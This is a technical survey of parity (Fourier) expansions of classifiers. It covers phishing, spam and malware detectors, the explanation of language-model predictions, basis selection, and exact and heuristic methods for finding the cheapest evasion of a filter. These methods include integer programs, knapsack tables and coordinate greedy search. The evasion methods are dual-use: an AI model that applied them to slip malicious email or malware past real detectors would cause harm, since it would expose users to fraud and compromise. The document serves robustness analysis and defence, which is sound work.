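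On the first data set, these classifiers caught 76.3% to 78.5% of the malicious domains, with overall accuracy of 98.5% to 98.7%. Three of them caught 39.2%, 59.5% and 69.7% when they used all 63 raw features. On the second set, the classifiers caught 60.8% to 78.6% using parities, with about 98.0% accuracy, while those three caught 59.6% to 70.5% using raw features. Another method, designed for rare malicious examples, caught 87.25% on the second set, but its accuracy was lower, at 95.87%.

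A few features were clearly enough for good results, but the evidence that parities of several features matter is much weaker. On the second set, a classifier using a single Boolean feature caught 78.61% of malicious domains at 98.02% accuracy, while one using all 91 raw features caught 70.9% at 98.61%. Duan found that parities of up to four features improved little on single ones and took much longer to compute, about 4,400 seconds rather than 665 for a decision tree using five features. Much of the gain over the raw features may therefore come from converting them to yes-or-no questions. The conversion also used the labels, and if it included domains later held out for testing, the results would look better than they should.

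### Short expansions of large models

Work on explaining large language models gives stronger evidence of interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) starts from one input, such as a film review, and treats each word as a feature that can be kept or replaced with a blank. It expands the model's output, for example its score for positive sentiment, as a function of these features. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" interact, and methods that score each word separately miss the double negative.

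The researchers can keep the parities orthogonal because they choose which words to blank out and can sample all combinations evenly. The parity representation is also robust to noise. If every output is off by at most δ, each Fourier coefficient is off by at most δ, because it is an average. In the 0/1 polynomial, the coefficient for a set of k features is computed by adding and subtracting up to 2ᵏ outputs, so its error can be as large as 2ᵏδ.

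Kang and colleagues designed the blanking patterns so that they could identify the large coefficients with an error-correcting code. This made inputs of about 1,000 features manageable. They measured success by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the output. By Parseval's identity, the variance is the weight of all the terms except the constant, so if the coefficients are exact, R² is the kept terms' share of that weight. Their approximations were up to 20% more faithful than those of methods without interactions, and most of the sets they found had fewer than five features. The tests mainly used small models, and the method can fail when the expansion isn't sparse.

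They also report that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the coefficients in their approximations were non-zero. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 1,000 features give about 10³⁰¹ parities, and even a billion terms would be a smaller share of them.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of small decision trees to a model's outputs and calculated the Fourier coefficients from the trees. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves with 2ᵈ terms each, so 500 trees of depth 3 could have up to 32,000 non-zero coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images with 60 to 85 features. The method also needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX.

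The trees work well because the interactions tend to form a hierarchy. On 20 examples from each of the two tasks, Butler and colleagues took the feature sets with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting sets also had large coefficients. The trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten random five-feature parities, which have no such hierarchy.

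Malware and spam detectors may not have this hierarchy either. The toy decision has a three-feature term but no two-feature terms, and majority rules in general have no terms of even degree. The language-model results also cover only variations of one input at a time. A short expansion around each of a thousand emails doesn't imply a short expansion for the whole filter, since the important parities may differ from one email to the next.

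## How is a small set of parities chosen?

Keeping the parities with the largest coefficients works when all possible inputs count equally and the defender can compute every coefficient. With a sample of real emails, or with thousands of features, the defender has to search for a good set. A common approach is greedy selection, which adds one parity at a time, each time choosing the one that helps most.

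### Greedy selection, step by step

The defender needs a sample of feature vectors and, for each one, the value f to be approximated, which may be a score or a decision. The procedure is:

1. Start with the constant and the single-feature parities.
2. Choose their weights by regression, which minimises the mean squared error on the sample.
3. Compute the residual for each input, which is f minus the current approximation.
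4. Find the parity that correlates most with the residual. Here the correlation, c, is the average of the residual times the parity, and its sign doesn't matter.
5. If |c| is above a preset threshold, add the parity and fit all the weights again. Otherwise stop.
6. Remove any parity whose weight has become very small, refit, and go back to step 3.

Without the pruning in step 6, this is what signal-processing researchers call orthogonal matching pursuit.

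The toy detector shows the steps best if the procedure starts from the empty set and all eight inputs count equally:

| Parities kept | Approximation | Mean squared error | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | none (all eight scores are 0) |
| χ₁ | −½χ₁ | ¾ | 6 of 8 |
| χ₁, χ₂ | −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ | ½ | 4 of 8 (the other four scores are 0) |
| χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ | −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ − ½χ₃ | ¼ | 8 of 8 |
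| χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, χ₁₂₃ | −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ − ½χ₃ + ½χ₁₂₃ | 0 | 8 of 8 |

At first the residual is f, and four parities tie with |c| = ½, so they are added in the order shown in the table. After χ₁ is added, the residual is f + ½χ₁, and its correlation with χ₁ is 0. Because the parities are orthogonal, its correlations with the other three haven't changed, and refitting doesn't change any weights. So with uniform inputs, greedy selection takes the coefficients from largest to smallest in absolute value, which is the best choice for any number of parities. The decisions improve less steadily than the error does. The second parity cancels the first on four emails and leaves them with a score of 0.

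The threshold limits how many parities the procedure can add. Adding a parity with weight c lowers the mean squared error by exactly c² on any sample, because a parity's square is always 1, and refitting can only lower the error further. The error of a ±1 decision starts at no more than 1, so without pruning, a threshold of 0.1 allows at most 100 additions. Pruning a term with weight w after a regression raises the error by at most w². If the pruning threshold is below the entry threshold and the procedure removes at most one parity for each one it adds, the error still falls every time, so the procedure can't cycle.

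### Why the starting set matters

In real email the parities aren't orthogonal, and a feature that stands in for several others can be chosen before them. Suppose the eight combinations of signs are equally common, and the defender wants to approximate the toy score, the number of signs minus 1.5. An older filter already tags every email that has at least two signs, and the new filter uses this tag as a fourth feature.

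If greedy selection starts from the empty set, the tag enters first, because its correlation with the score is −0.75 and that of each sign is only −0.5. The parity that correlates most with the residual is then χ₁₂₃, and refitting gives

score = −χ₄ − ½χ₁₂₃.

This formula is exact on every email in the sample and shorter than the one that actually produces the score, −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ − ½χ₃. But suppose an email with all three signs bypasses the older filter and so has no tag. Its real score is 1.5, while the shorter formula gives −0.5, so the email would get through.

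Starting with the constant and the single features avoids the mistake here. The first regression gives each sign a weight of −½ and the tag a weight of 0, so the error is already 0 and pruning removes the tag. This works because the score is a weighted sum of single features. If the function also depends on interactions between features, the same start is not guaranteed to avoid the mistake.

Greedy selection can also choose more parities than necessary, because it never compares whole sets of them. Comparing every possible set is rarely practical. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the smallest set of terms that reaches a given accuracy in a regression is NP-hard in general.

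### An integer program for the next parity

Step 4 asks for the best of 2ⁿ − 1 parities. An integer program can express this search without listing them. Let bᵢ be 1 if feature i belongs to the new parity's set and 0 if it doesn't. Email j in the sample has features xⱼᵢ and residual rⱼ. The number of features from the set that are present in email j is Σᵢ bᵢxⱼᵢ, and the program requires

Σᵢ bᵢxⱼᵢ = 2hⱼ + kⱼ,

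where hⱼ is a whole number (possibly 0) and kⱼ is 0 or 1. Every count can be written this way, and kⱼ is 1 exactly when the count is odd. The value of the parity on email j is therefore φⱼ = 1 − 2kⱼ. The constraint is linear because the xⱼᵢ are known numbers and only the bᵢ, hⱼ and kⱼ are unknown.

For the set {link, sender}, b is (1, 0, 1). An email with a mismatched link and urgent wording has a count of 1. Since 1 = 2·0 + 1, k = 1 and the parity is −1. An email with all three signs has a count of 2. Since 2 = 2·1 + 0, k = 0 and the parity is +1.

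The quantity to maximise is the absolute value of Σⱼ rⱼφⱼ, which isn't linear. The program gets around this by writing the sum as δ₁ − δ₂, where neither part is negative, and maximising δ₁ + δ₂. If one part is 0, then δ₁ + δ₂ is the absolute value. Nothing so far stops a solver from raising both parts by the same amount for ever, so a further variable q, either 0 or 1, forces one of them to be 0. The whole program is:

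- maximise δ₁ + δ₂
- subject to δ₁ − δ₂ = Σⱼ rⱼφⱼ
- 0 ≤ δ₁ ≤ Lq and 0 ≤ δ₂ ≤ L(1 − q)
- Σᵢ bᵢxⱼᵢ = 2hⱼ + kⱼ and φⱼ = 1 − 2kⱼ for every email j
- Σᵢ bᵢ ≥ 1

Here L is any upper bound on the absolute value of the sum, such as Σⱼ |rⱼ|. The last constraint rules out the constant, which is already in the basis.

With n features and N emails, the program has n + 3N + 3 variables: one bᵢ for each feature, one each of hⱼ, kⱼ and φⱼ for each email, and q, δ₁ and δ₂. Thirty features and 400 emails give 1,233 variables, of which 431 are 0 or 1 and another 400 are whole numbers. This is far fewer than the entries in a list of a billion parities, but the number of variables is a poor predictor of how long the program takes to solve.

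The linear program obtained by allowing fractions gives almost no information about the true maximum. If hⱼ can be a fraction, any email with at least one feature from the set can have kⱼ = 0 or kⱼ = 1, whichever gives the higher value. In the first step of the toy example, the relaxed program reaches 8, the most that any function with values of ±1 could reach on eight emails, but the true maximum is 4. A solver that relies on such bounds can discard very few candidates until it has fixed many of the variables, so it may come close to checking every set.

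### Where the program comes from

Panda and Vorobeychik published this program in 2018 for attack planning, where an attacker takes a series of steps towards a goal and the defender changes the starting conditions to make the attack less rewarding. The inputs are yes-or-no facts about the attacker's situation, and the function to approximate is the attacker's expected reward after taking a given action. A learning algorithm improves its estimates of that reward by trial and error, and every so often the integer program picks a new parity. This loop resembles the six steps above, except that small gradient steps replace the full regression.

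Each action has its own set of weights, but the program adds up the residuals over all actions. If a parity should count positively for one action and negatively for another, the two can cancel, and the program may miss that parity. A classifier with a single score avoids this problem.

*Greedy Linear Value Function Approximation for Factored Markov Decision* (2002) had already described methods for automatically constructing basis functions for planning problems, with a guarantee that the average absolute error falls. *Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs* (Panda and Vorobeychik, 2017) later used parities to represent the attacker's expected reward when the defender blocks some actions.

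The 2018 experiments used problems with up to 60 yes-or-no variables and samples of 40 to 400 observations. The problems came from a planning competition and concerned computer maintenance, course advice and wildfires, which Panda and Vorobeychik admit have little to do with security. The defender did about as well with the parity method as with neural networks or with a slower method that solves the planning problem more directly, which suggests the chosen parities were good enough for these problems. But the experiments didn't compare them with single-feature parities alone, so the results don't show how much the integer program contributed.

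For classifiers, the closest work is *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), in which Li and Vorobeychik introduce a way to estimate a compact parity basis for the defender's decision function and use it to shrink a linear program that would otherwise be too large to solve. Their task differs from approximating an existing classifier because the defender is still choosing the decision rule. Greedy selection needs the value of f on every email in the sample, which anyone with a trained model can compute. Their defender has no such values, so the basis has to suit rules that are not yet known.

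### Why the search is hard in the worst case

If every residual is +1 or −1, the best parity is the one that matches these signs on as many emails as possible, or on as few as possible, since a negative weight flips the parity's sign.

Coding theorists know this problem as decoding a linear code. Such a code protects a short message against errors by sending a longer string of digits, each of which is the parity of some of the message's digits. Decoding means finding the message whose string is closest to the one received. In the search for a parity, the unknown set b is the message, each email contributes one digit of the string, and the signs of the residuals are the received string. Berlekamp, McEliece and van Tilborg proved in 1978 that decoding an arbitrary linear code is NP-hard.

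If some parity matches every sign, Gaussian elimination can find one quickly, because each email gives a linear equation in the bᵢ, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. But elimination adds equations together, and a sum is wrong whenever it includes an odd number of wrong equations. If 10% of the signs are wrong, a sum of ten equations is wrong about 45% of the time. A sum of thirty is wrong almost exactly half the time, so it is almost useless for finding the bᵢ.

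Håstad showed in 2001 that even finding a rough answer can be NP-hard. When every email has exactly three features present and some parity matches 99% of the signs, finding a parity that matches just 51% is still NP-hard.

These results concern the worst possible samples, but random ones don't seem to be much easier. In learning parity with noise, the inputs are random and the labels come from a hidden parity, with some fraction of them reversed. A number of examples proportional to n is enough to determine the hidden set, but nobody knows how to find it quickly. The method that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003 takes about 2^(n/log n) time, only slightly better than trying every set. Cryptographers are confident enough that the problem is hard to base encryption schemes on it.

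Despite this, a defender may still be able to find useful parities. With thirty features, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform can check every parity on a sample. In the hard cases, the classifier correlates with one large parity but with no smaller one. A spam filter is unlikely to behave this way, because people choose features that are individually informative. Greedy selection also doesn't need the best parity at every step. A solver that stops early with a correlation of 0.3 still lowers the error by at least 0.09.

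### Searching with chosen queries

The hardness results assume a fixed sample, but someone who owns a model can also run it on inputs they choose. If the model is a single hidden parity, the owner can take any input, switch one feature and see whether the label changes. It changes exactly when the feature belongs to the parity, so testing all n features this way reveals the whole parity. If some labels are wrong, the owner repeats each switch on many random inputs and takes the majority result.

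In 1989, Goldreich and Levin published a search algorithm that extends this to functions with many parities. It finds every parity whose coefficient has absolute value above a chosen threshold t, without checking the others one by one. Goldreich and Levin developed the algorithm for cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour adapted it for their work on decision trees.

The search sorts the parities into groups, taking the features in order. It first splits the parities into two groups by whether they include feature 1, then splits each group by whether they include feature 2, and so on. At every stage it estimates each group's weight, the sum of its squared coefficients, and discards the group if the weight is below t², since no coefficient in it can be as large as t. The squared coefficients of a ±1 decision add up to 1, so at most 1/t² groups remain after any stage.

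What makes this practical is that the search can estimate a group's weight without knowing any of its coefficients. Take the group of sets that contain exactly the features in A among the first k features. Let y and y′ be two independent random settings of the first k features, and let z be a random setting of the rest. The group's weight is

average of f(y, z) · f(y′, z) · χ_A(y) · χ_A(y′).

For a fixed z, averaging f(y, z)χ_A(y) over y removes every parity outside the group and leaves a function of z whose Fourier coefficients are the coefficients in the group. By Parseval's identity, the average square of that function is the group's weight. If y and y′ are independent, the product f(y, z)χ_A(y)f(y′, z)χ_A(y′) averages to the square at z, so there is no need to compute the average over y first.

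Each estimate needs pairs of inputs whose first k features are random and whose remaining features are the same in both inputs. A collection of ordinary emails contains few such pairs, so the method needs chosen queries.

Suppose a filter has thirty features but applies the toy rule to the first three and ignores the rest. It has four non-zero coefficients, each ½ in absolute value. The search tests two groups at the first stage, four at the second, and eight at each of the remaining 28, because four groups survive each stage from the second on. That makes 230 tests, instead of a separate check of each of about a billion coefficients. By a standard bound, about 2,150 pairs of inputs per test are enough to get all 230 right with 99% probability, which takes just under a million queries in total.

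Finding smaller coefficients takes far more queries. If t is halved, four times as many groups can remain in the search, and each weight must be estimated four times as precisely, which takes sixteen times as many samples. The simple version of the search may therefore need 64 times as many queries.

The method also uses the uniform average, so it describes the model over all feature vectors, including those that no email could have. It therefore can't be applied directly to human judgements, because people can only label emails that exist.

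### Listing the small parities

When the defender has only a sample, the simplest alternative is to list every parity up to some size and use a regression to select among them. With thirty features, there are 466 parities of at most two features (counting the constant), 4,526 of at most three and 31,931 of at most four.

The lasso, a standard form of sparse regression, minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets small weights to exactly 0. With uniform inputs, it moves every weight towards 0 by λ/2, stopping at 0. At λ = 0.4, the toy detector's four weights shrink from ½ to 0.3, and any coefficient smaller than 0.2 in absolute value would become 0. The defender can then refit the weights of the remaining parities without the penalty. Unlike greedy selection, the lasso chooses all the weights together, so a bad early choice can't constrain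 later ones.

Ranking parities by coefficients estimated one at a time, as Duan did, can fill the basis with near copies of one parity when features tend to occur together. A joint regression is less prone to this, because adding a second copy hardly lowers the error.

A list misses any parity larger than its size limit. For the toy detector, a list of parities on up to two features leaves an error of ¼ however many emails the defender collects. Considering larger parities only if they extend one that has already proved useful also fails on the toy detector, because none of its two-feature parities has any weight, so the search never reaches χ₁₂₃.

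When the number of features is moderate, listing all the small parities is still hard to improve on. The 2018 planning experiments used at most 60 features, which give about 6 million parities of at most five features. Checking all of them against 400 observations takes about 2.4 billion multiplications, which can be done in seconds. An integer program that searches the same parities offers little advantage at that size. It becomes more attractive when the important parities are large or when there are thousands of features. For example, the 16,978 Drebin features in one of the malware studies give 144 million parities of just two features.

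Searching without a size limit also makes it more likely that the chosen parity fits only noise. Suppose the residuals on 400 emails are random coin tosses. A parity picked in advance would typically have a correlation of about 0.05 with them. The best of all the parities on sixty features would have a correlation above 0.4, nearly as large as the real coefficients in the toy detector, while the best parity of at most three features would reach only about 0.2. A defender who searches a very large set of parities should therefore check each new parity on fresh emails before trusting it, or keep drawing new samples so that the weight of any parity that fit only noise shrinks and pruning removes it.

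### Parities that coincide on the data

A larger sample removes chance correlations, but it doesn't help distinguish features that always occur together. In the earlier case, every email has both a mismatched link and urgent wording, or neither. χ₁ and χ₂ are then equal on the whole sample, and so are three more pairs of parities: χ₃ and χ₁₂₃, χ₁₃ and χ₂₃, and the constant and χ₁₂. Both members of a pair have the same correlation with any residual. Swapping one for the other doesn't change the objective of the lasso or the integer program, so which one the integer program returns depends on the solver.

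On this sample, the toy detector flags exactly the emails with the link and the wording, so −χ₁ and −χ₂ both reproduce its decisions. They disagree once an attacker removes one of the two signs:

| Change the attacker makes | Signs left | Toy detector | −χ₁ | −χ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removes wording from an email with all three signs | link, sender | flagged | flagged | passes |
| removes wording from an email with link and wording | link | passes | flagged | passes |
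| removes link from an email with link and wording | wording | passes | passes | flagged |

A defender who kept χ₂ would conclude that an attacker with all three signs can evade detection by dropping the urgent wording, at a cost of 1. But the real detector still flags the altered email, and the true minimum cost is 3. A defender who kept χ₁ would make the opposite mistake on the second email and miss an evasion that works. If the two signs also always occur together in held-out mail, testing on that mail won't reveal either mistake.

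This ambiguity is unavoidable when there are more features than examples and no limit on the size of the parities. Two parities have the same value on every email in the sample exactly when each email contains an even number of the features that belong to only one of their sets. Each email therefore contributes one linear equation, and N emails with n features leave at least 2ⁿ⁻ᴺ solutions. With 16,978 features and 10,000 apps, every parity belongs to a group of at least 2⁶⁹⁷⁸ that are identical on all the apps. Keeping only small parities removes most of these alternatives, but it doesn't separate two single features that always appear together, as an Android permission and the system call that requires it might.

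Features that nearly always occur together cause almost as much trouble. If one email in a thousand has the link without the wording, χ₁ and χ₂ differ only on that email, and mislabeling it could make the defender pick the wrong parity.

The owner of a model can settle the matter by running it on a few vectors with only one of the two features. In the example, a vector with just the link and an unknown sender already rules out −χ₂. If the defender is learning from human labels instead, someone has to alter real emails and ask people to judge the results. Some combinations of features need no such check because nobody can produce them. A domain registered within the last week was also registered within the last month, so an attacker can't exploit a disagreement about domains with the first feature but not the second.

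## How is the cheapest evasion computed from the parity form?

With the parities and their weights fixed, the attacker starts from a malicious email x and looks for the lowest-cost altered email x′ that passes the filter. A defender can solve the same problem to find out how well the filter protects against that email. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the score contains interactions between features.

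### Linear scores

Let f be the score minus the threshold, so that an email passes when f is negative. If f contains only a constant and single-feature parities, switching feature i changes f by the same amount whatever the other features are. The resulting drop in f, called the gain gᵢ, is twice the value of feature i's term at x, by the bit-flip identity.

If every switch costs the same, the attacker switches features in descending order of gain until f is negative. No other set of the same size lowers f further, so this uses the fewest possible switches.

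With unequal costs, the attacker needs the cheapest set of features whose gains add up to more than f(x). This is a version of the knapsack problem, and choosing features in order of gain per unit of cost can miss the cheapest set. Suppose f(x) is 3.5, feature A has a gain of 3 at a cost of 2, and feature B has a gain of 4 at a cost of 3. A has the better ratio, but an attacker who starts with A still needs B, for a total cost of 5, while B alone is enough at a cost of 3.

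Dalvi and colleagues used this connection to prove that the attack is NP-hard, but they also gave a practical way to solve it. They round the gains to whole numbers of small steps and fill in a table. Let C(i, t) be the lowest cost of lowering the score by at least t steps using only the first i features. Then

C(i, t) = min{ C(i − 1, t), aᵢ + C(i − 1, t − gᵢ) },

because the attacker either leaves feature i alone or pays aᵢ to switch it. In the toy detector, an email with all three signs is 1.5 above the threshold and each removal lowers the score by 1, so the attacker must lower it by 2:

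| Signs the attacker may remove | Cost of lowering the score by 1 | Cost of lowering it by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| link | 3 | impossible |
| link, wording | 1 | 4 |
| link, wording, sender | 1 | 3 |

The last entry is the minimum cost, 3. The table has one row per feature and one column per step. For a detector with 16,978 features and an email 5 points above the threshold, rounding gains to thousandths gives a table of about 85 million entries, which a computer can fill in within seconds. The problem becomes hard only when the weights need so many digits that rounding them would change the answer.

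Dalvi and colleagues also give a test that can rule out an attack without filling in the table. In the toy example, changing the wording lowers the score the most per unit of cost, with a ratio of 1, so lowering the score by 1.5 costs at least 1.5. A phisher who gains only 1 from a delivered message will therefore not change the email.

### An integer program for scores with interactions

Once features interact, as the signs in the toy decision do, a switch no longer has a fixed gain.

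The integer program that searches for a new parity treats the emails as known and the feature set as unknown. Panda and Vorobeychik use the same encoding with the roles reversed. Their defender pays to change an attacker's starting conditions, and an attacker who pays to change an email faces the same kind of optimisation. For every set S in the basis, with weight wₛ, the program requires

Σ x′ᵢ = 2hₛ + kₛ and φₛ = 1 − 2kₛ,

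where the sum runs over the features in S, so that φₛ is the value of the parity at x′. The cost is also linear, because x is known. A feature present in x adds aᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ) and an absent one adds aᵢx′ᵢ. The attacker who wants the cheapest change solves this program:

- minimise cost(x′)
- subject to Σ wₛφₛ ≤ −ε
- the two equations above for every S in the basis
- x′ᵢ and kₛ are 0 or 1, and hₛ is a whole number, possibly 0

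The small positive number ε is needed because solvers don't accept strict inequalities. With thirty features and 200 parities, the program has 630 variables, and the thirty x′ᵢ determine all the others.

An attacker who wants the best trade-off minimises β · min{0, f(x′)} + cost(x′), which isn't linear. Li and Vorobeychik instead minimise βf(x′) + cost(x′), which needs no constraint on the score. This finds the best evasion whenever some evasion makes the original objective negative. The new objective has the same value at that evasion, so its minimum is also negative. Since cost(x′) can't be negative, f must be negative at the minimum, where the two objectives are equal.

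Even when no evasion is worthwhile, minimizing the new objective can produce an email that passes the filter. Li and Vorobeychik keep the original only if the filter would still flag the altered email, which is too weak a check. With β = 2.5 and the toy score, the minimum is the email with just the link, with a total of −1.25 + 3 = 1.75. Changing nothing gives 0 under the attacker's real objective, so the attacker should also check that the total is negative.

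Restrictions on the attacker are easy to add. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, identify features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. The program can fix such a feature with the equation x′ᵢ = xᵢ. If one feature implies another, an inequality can exclude the impossible combination. For example, "registered within the last week" implies "registered within the last month", so the constraint is x′(week) ≤ x′(month).

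### The toy attack, worked through

Take the exact toy decision, f = −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ − ½χ₃ + ½χ₁₂₃, and the email with all three signs. A single-feature parity is just 1 − 2x′ᵢ, so only χ₁₂₃ needs the extra variables, with x′₁ + x′₂ + x′₃ = 2h + k. Substituting these into f gives

f = −1 + x′₁ + x′₂ + x′₃ − k = 2h − 1.

The detector therefore flags the email when h = 1 and passes it when h = 0. If h = 0, the number of signs equals k, which is at most 1. The whole program reduces to

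minimise 3(1 − x′₁) + (1 − x′₂) + 2(1 − x′₃), subject to x′₁ + x′₂ + x′₃ ≤ 1.

The attacker can keep one sign. The mismatched link costs the most to remove, so the cheapest evasion keeps it and removes the other two signs, for a total cost of 3.

The form of the score constraint affects how quickly a solver finds this. If the constraint only requires f to be just below 0, the relaxed program can set h to almost ½ and k to 1. The relaxed solution then keeps the link and nearly all of the unknown sender, and the lower bound on the cost is only about 1. But a decision can only be +1 or −1, so the constraint can be tightened to f ≤ −1. This forces h = 0 even when fractions are allowed, and raises the bound to the true cost of 3.

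Most scores don't simplify like this, and fractional values of hₛ then make the bounds weak. Small parities have a tighter encoding. For a pair of features, four inequalities can replace the equation with h:

k ≤ x′₁ + x′₂, k ≤ 2 − x′₁ − x′₂, k ≥ x′₁ − x′₂, k ≥ x′₂ − x′₁.

When x′₁ and x′₂ are each 0 or 1, these inequalities force k to be 1 if exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. The only fractional solutions they allow are weighted averages of the four solutions with 0/1 features. A parity of d features needs 2ᵈ inequalities, so the method suits parities of two or three features better than parities of ten.

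### Switching one feature at a time

A simpler search changes one feature at a time and keeps only the changes that help. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, call this coordinate greedy. For Boolean features, it works as follows:

1. Start from the malicious email.
2. Pick a feature at random and try switching it.
3. Keep the switch if it lowers βf(x′) + cost(x′).
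4. Repeat until the objective has almost stopped improving.
5. If the filter still flags the result, send the original email instead.

On the exact toy decision, this search fails immediately. With β = 5, the email with all three signs has a total of 5. Removing any one sign leaves two, so the decision stays at +1 and the cost of the removal raises the total to 6, 7 or 8. The search therefore rejects every switch and never reaches the email with only the link, whose total is −5 + 3 = −2.

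On the truncated sum −½χ₁ − ½χ₂ − ½χ₃, the search makes progress. Removing the wording lowers the total from 7.5 to 3.5, removing the sender as well lowers it to 0.5, and removing the last sign lowers it to −1.5. The order doesn't matter, because each removal changes the total by −5 plus its own cost. The same is true of any linear score when each feature has its own cost, since the objective is then a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. Trying each feature once therefore finds the optimum.

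The truncated sum, however, rewards removals even after the email passes, so it leads to a different email. If the attacker only needs to pass, removing all three signs adds an unnecessary 3 to the cost. The attacker can fix this by checking against the exact decision and restoring the link, which has the highest removal cost of the signs that can be restored with the email still passing.

Li and colleagues deal with stalling by repeating the search from random starting points and keeping the best result. On the exact toy decision, the search can end at the original email or at any of the three emails with a single sign. A random start reaches each of these four with probability ¼, so ten starts miss the best attack about 6% of the time.

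The search does much worse on some functions. One example is the rule that flags any email with at least one of thirty signs, applied to an email with all thirty. If the search uses the decision, almost every starting point leads back to the original email, because restoring signs saves money and removing them rarely changes the label. Only 31 of the billion starting points can lead to the email with no signs. These are that email itself and the thirty emails with a single sign. If the search uses the linear score, one pass is enough.

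### Results on email and malware

Li and colleagues tested the search on the Enron email collection, using 2,000 features that recorded which words each email contained. They attacked naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a three-layer neural network. The attacks greatly reduced the effectiveness of the undefended classifiers. The neural network was less robust than the others, although it had been more robust than the linear classifiers when the features were word frequencies.

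They report that the probability of missing the best attack fell quickly towards zero as they added random starts, and Li and Vorobeychik found the same in their later work. However, measuring this probability requires an exact method to find the best attack. The probability also depends on the classifier, as the thirty-feature rule shows.

Tong and colleagues used the same search against detectors of malicious PDF files. Three of these detectors had Boolean features, with 6,087, 961 and 135 features respectively. The objective was the score plus a small constant times the number of switched features, and they also used several random starts. They chose this search over gradient methods because the features were Boolean.

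Coordinate greedy can also handle costs that don't fit directly into a linear objective. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used a cost of exp(λ√(d + 1)), where d is the number of switched Boolean features. An integer program could handle this cost by solving a separate problem for each value of d, but coordinate greedy only has to evaluate the formula.

### Speed and guarantees

Each step of coordinate greedy is fast on a parity sum, because switching a feature changes only the terms that contain it. With 60 features and 200 parities of three features each, a feature appears in ten terms on average, so a pass over all the features updates about 600 terms. A thousand starts with ten passes each need about 6 million updates, which take well under a second.

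The integer program can take far longer than coordinate greedy, but it can prove that no cheaper evasion exists. Even if the solver stops early, it gives a lower bound. If the best evasion so far costs 5 and the bound is 4, the minimum lies between them, whereas coordinate greedy would give only the 5 and no lower bound. Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that a filter designed to resist the attacks a heuristic finds may still be open to better ones. The two methods also work well together, because a solver that starts with a good evasion from coordinate greedy can immediately discard any group of inputs whose lower bound is above that evasion's cost.

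Speed matters most when the attack is one step of a larger calculation. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, for example, builds the adversary's best response into the optimisation of the defender's decisions.

Panda and Vorobeychik compared the integer program with two other methods. The first changes one variable at a time to raise a neural network's estimate of the attacker's reward. They found that this could be slow with many variables, so the second replaces the network with a linear function near the current point, solves an integer program for that function, and repeats from the result. The second method tended to scale best. The published run times include learning the reward, so they allow only a rough comparison and don't show how long the integer program takes by itself.

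### Why the general problem stays hard

Parities of just two features are enough to make evasion NP-hard. Take any network of points and lines. Make each point a feature, and for each line add the parity of the two features it joins, with weight 1. An input divides the points into two groups, present and absent. A line contributes −1 if it joins points in different groups and +1 otherwise, so with m lines,

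score = m − 2 × (number of lines between the groups).

The lowest possible score therefore comes from the division with the most lines between the groups. Finding that division is the maximum-cut problem, which Karp showed in 1972 to be NP-hard. If the threshold is m − 2c + 1, an email passes exactly when at least c lines run between the groups, so it is NP-hard even to decide whether any email passes, whatever its cost. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an evasion within twice the minimum cost, or within any other fixed multiple, for every score of this kind.

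For three features joined in a triangle, the score is χ₁₂ + χ₁₃ + χ₂₃. It is 3 when the features are all present or all absent. Otherwise, one feature differs from the other two, so two of the parities are −1, the third is 1, and the score is −1. If an input must score below −2 to pass, no input can pass. Checking the parities one at a time would miss this, because each can be −1 by itself.

The difficulty also depends on the signs of the interaction weights. A positive weight on a pair means that the two features are more suspicious together than their separate effects would suggest, and every pair in maximum cut has a positive weight. If every pair has a negative weight, so that the second feature adds less suspicion when the first is present, the trade-off problem becomes a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly even with thousands of features. The cheapest-change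 problem can still be hard, because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case.

Finding the cheapest evasion can be hard even when the score is written as a sum of parities, because the maximum-cut score already has that form. It is easier when the sum has few terms. With m parities besides the constant, the score depends only on their signs, which have at most 2ᵐ combinations. The attacker can keep a table of the cheapest known way to produce each combination and update it one feature at a time. Switching a feature reverses the parities that contain it, so each update takes one comparison per entry. After the last feature, the cheapest entry with a passing score is the exact answer.

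This takes about n·2ᵐ steps. For m = 20 parities and n = 16,978 features, that is about 18 billion steps, which a computer can do in minutes. With 200 parities, the table would be impossibly large, so the attacker has to rely on a solver to exclude most combinations. Good solvers often manage this, but there is no useful guarantee on their running time.

### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

Some classifiers allow an exact attack without a parity expansion. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) formulates one as an integer program for models that sum the outputs of many decision trees. For Boolean features, the program has one 0/1 variable per feature and one variable per leaf. The leaf variables of each tree must sum to 1. At every test in the tree, constraints set the leaf variables on the wrong side to 0, which leaves only the leaf that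 the input reaches. The score is linear because it is the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's variable times its output.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared the smallest changes that fooled several kinds of model on handwritten digit recognition. Boosted trees and random forests were consistently fooled by the smallest changes, although their accuracy was competitive. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses the same attack as its strongest test, which assumes the attacker knows the whole model. If the solver reports that the program has no solution, no permitted change evades the model.

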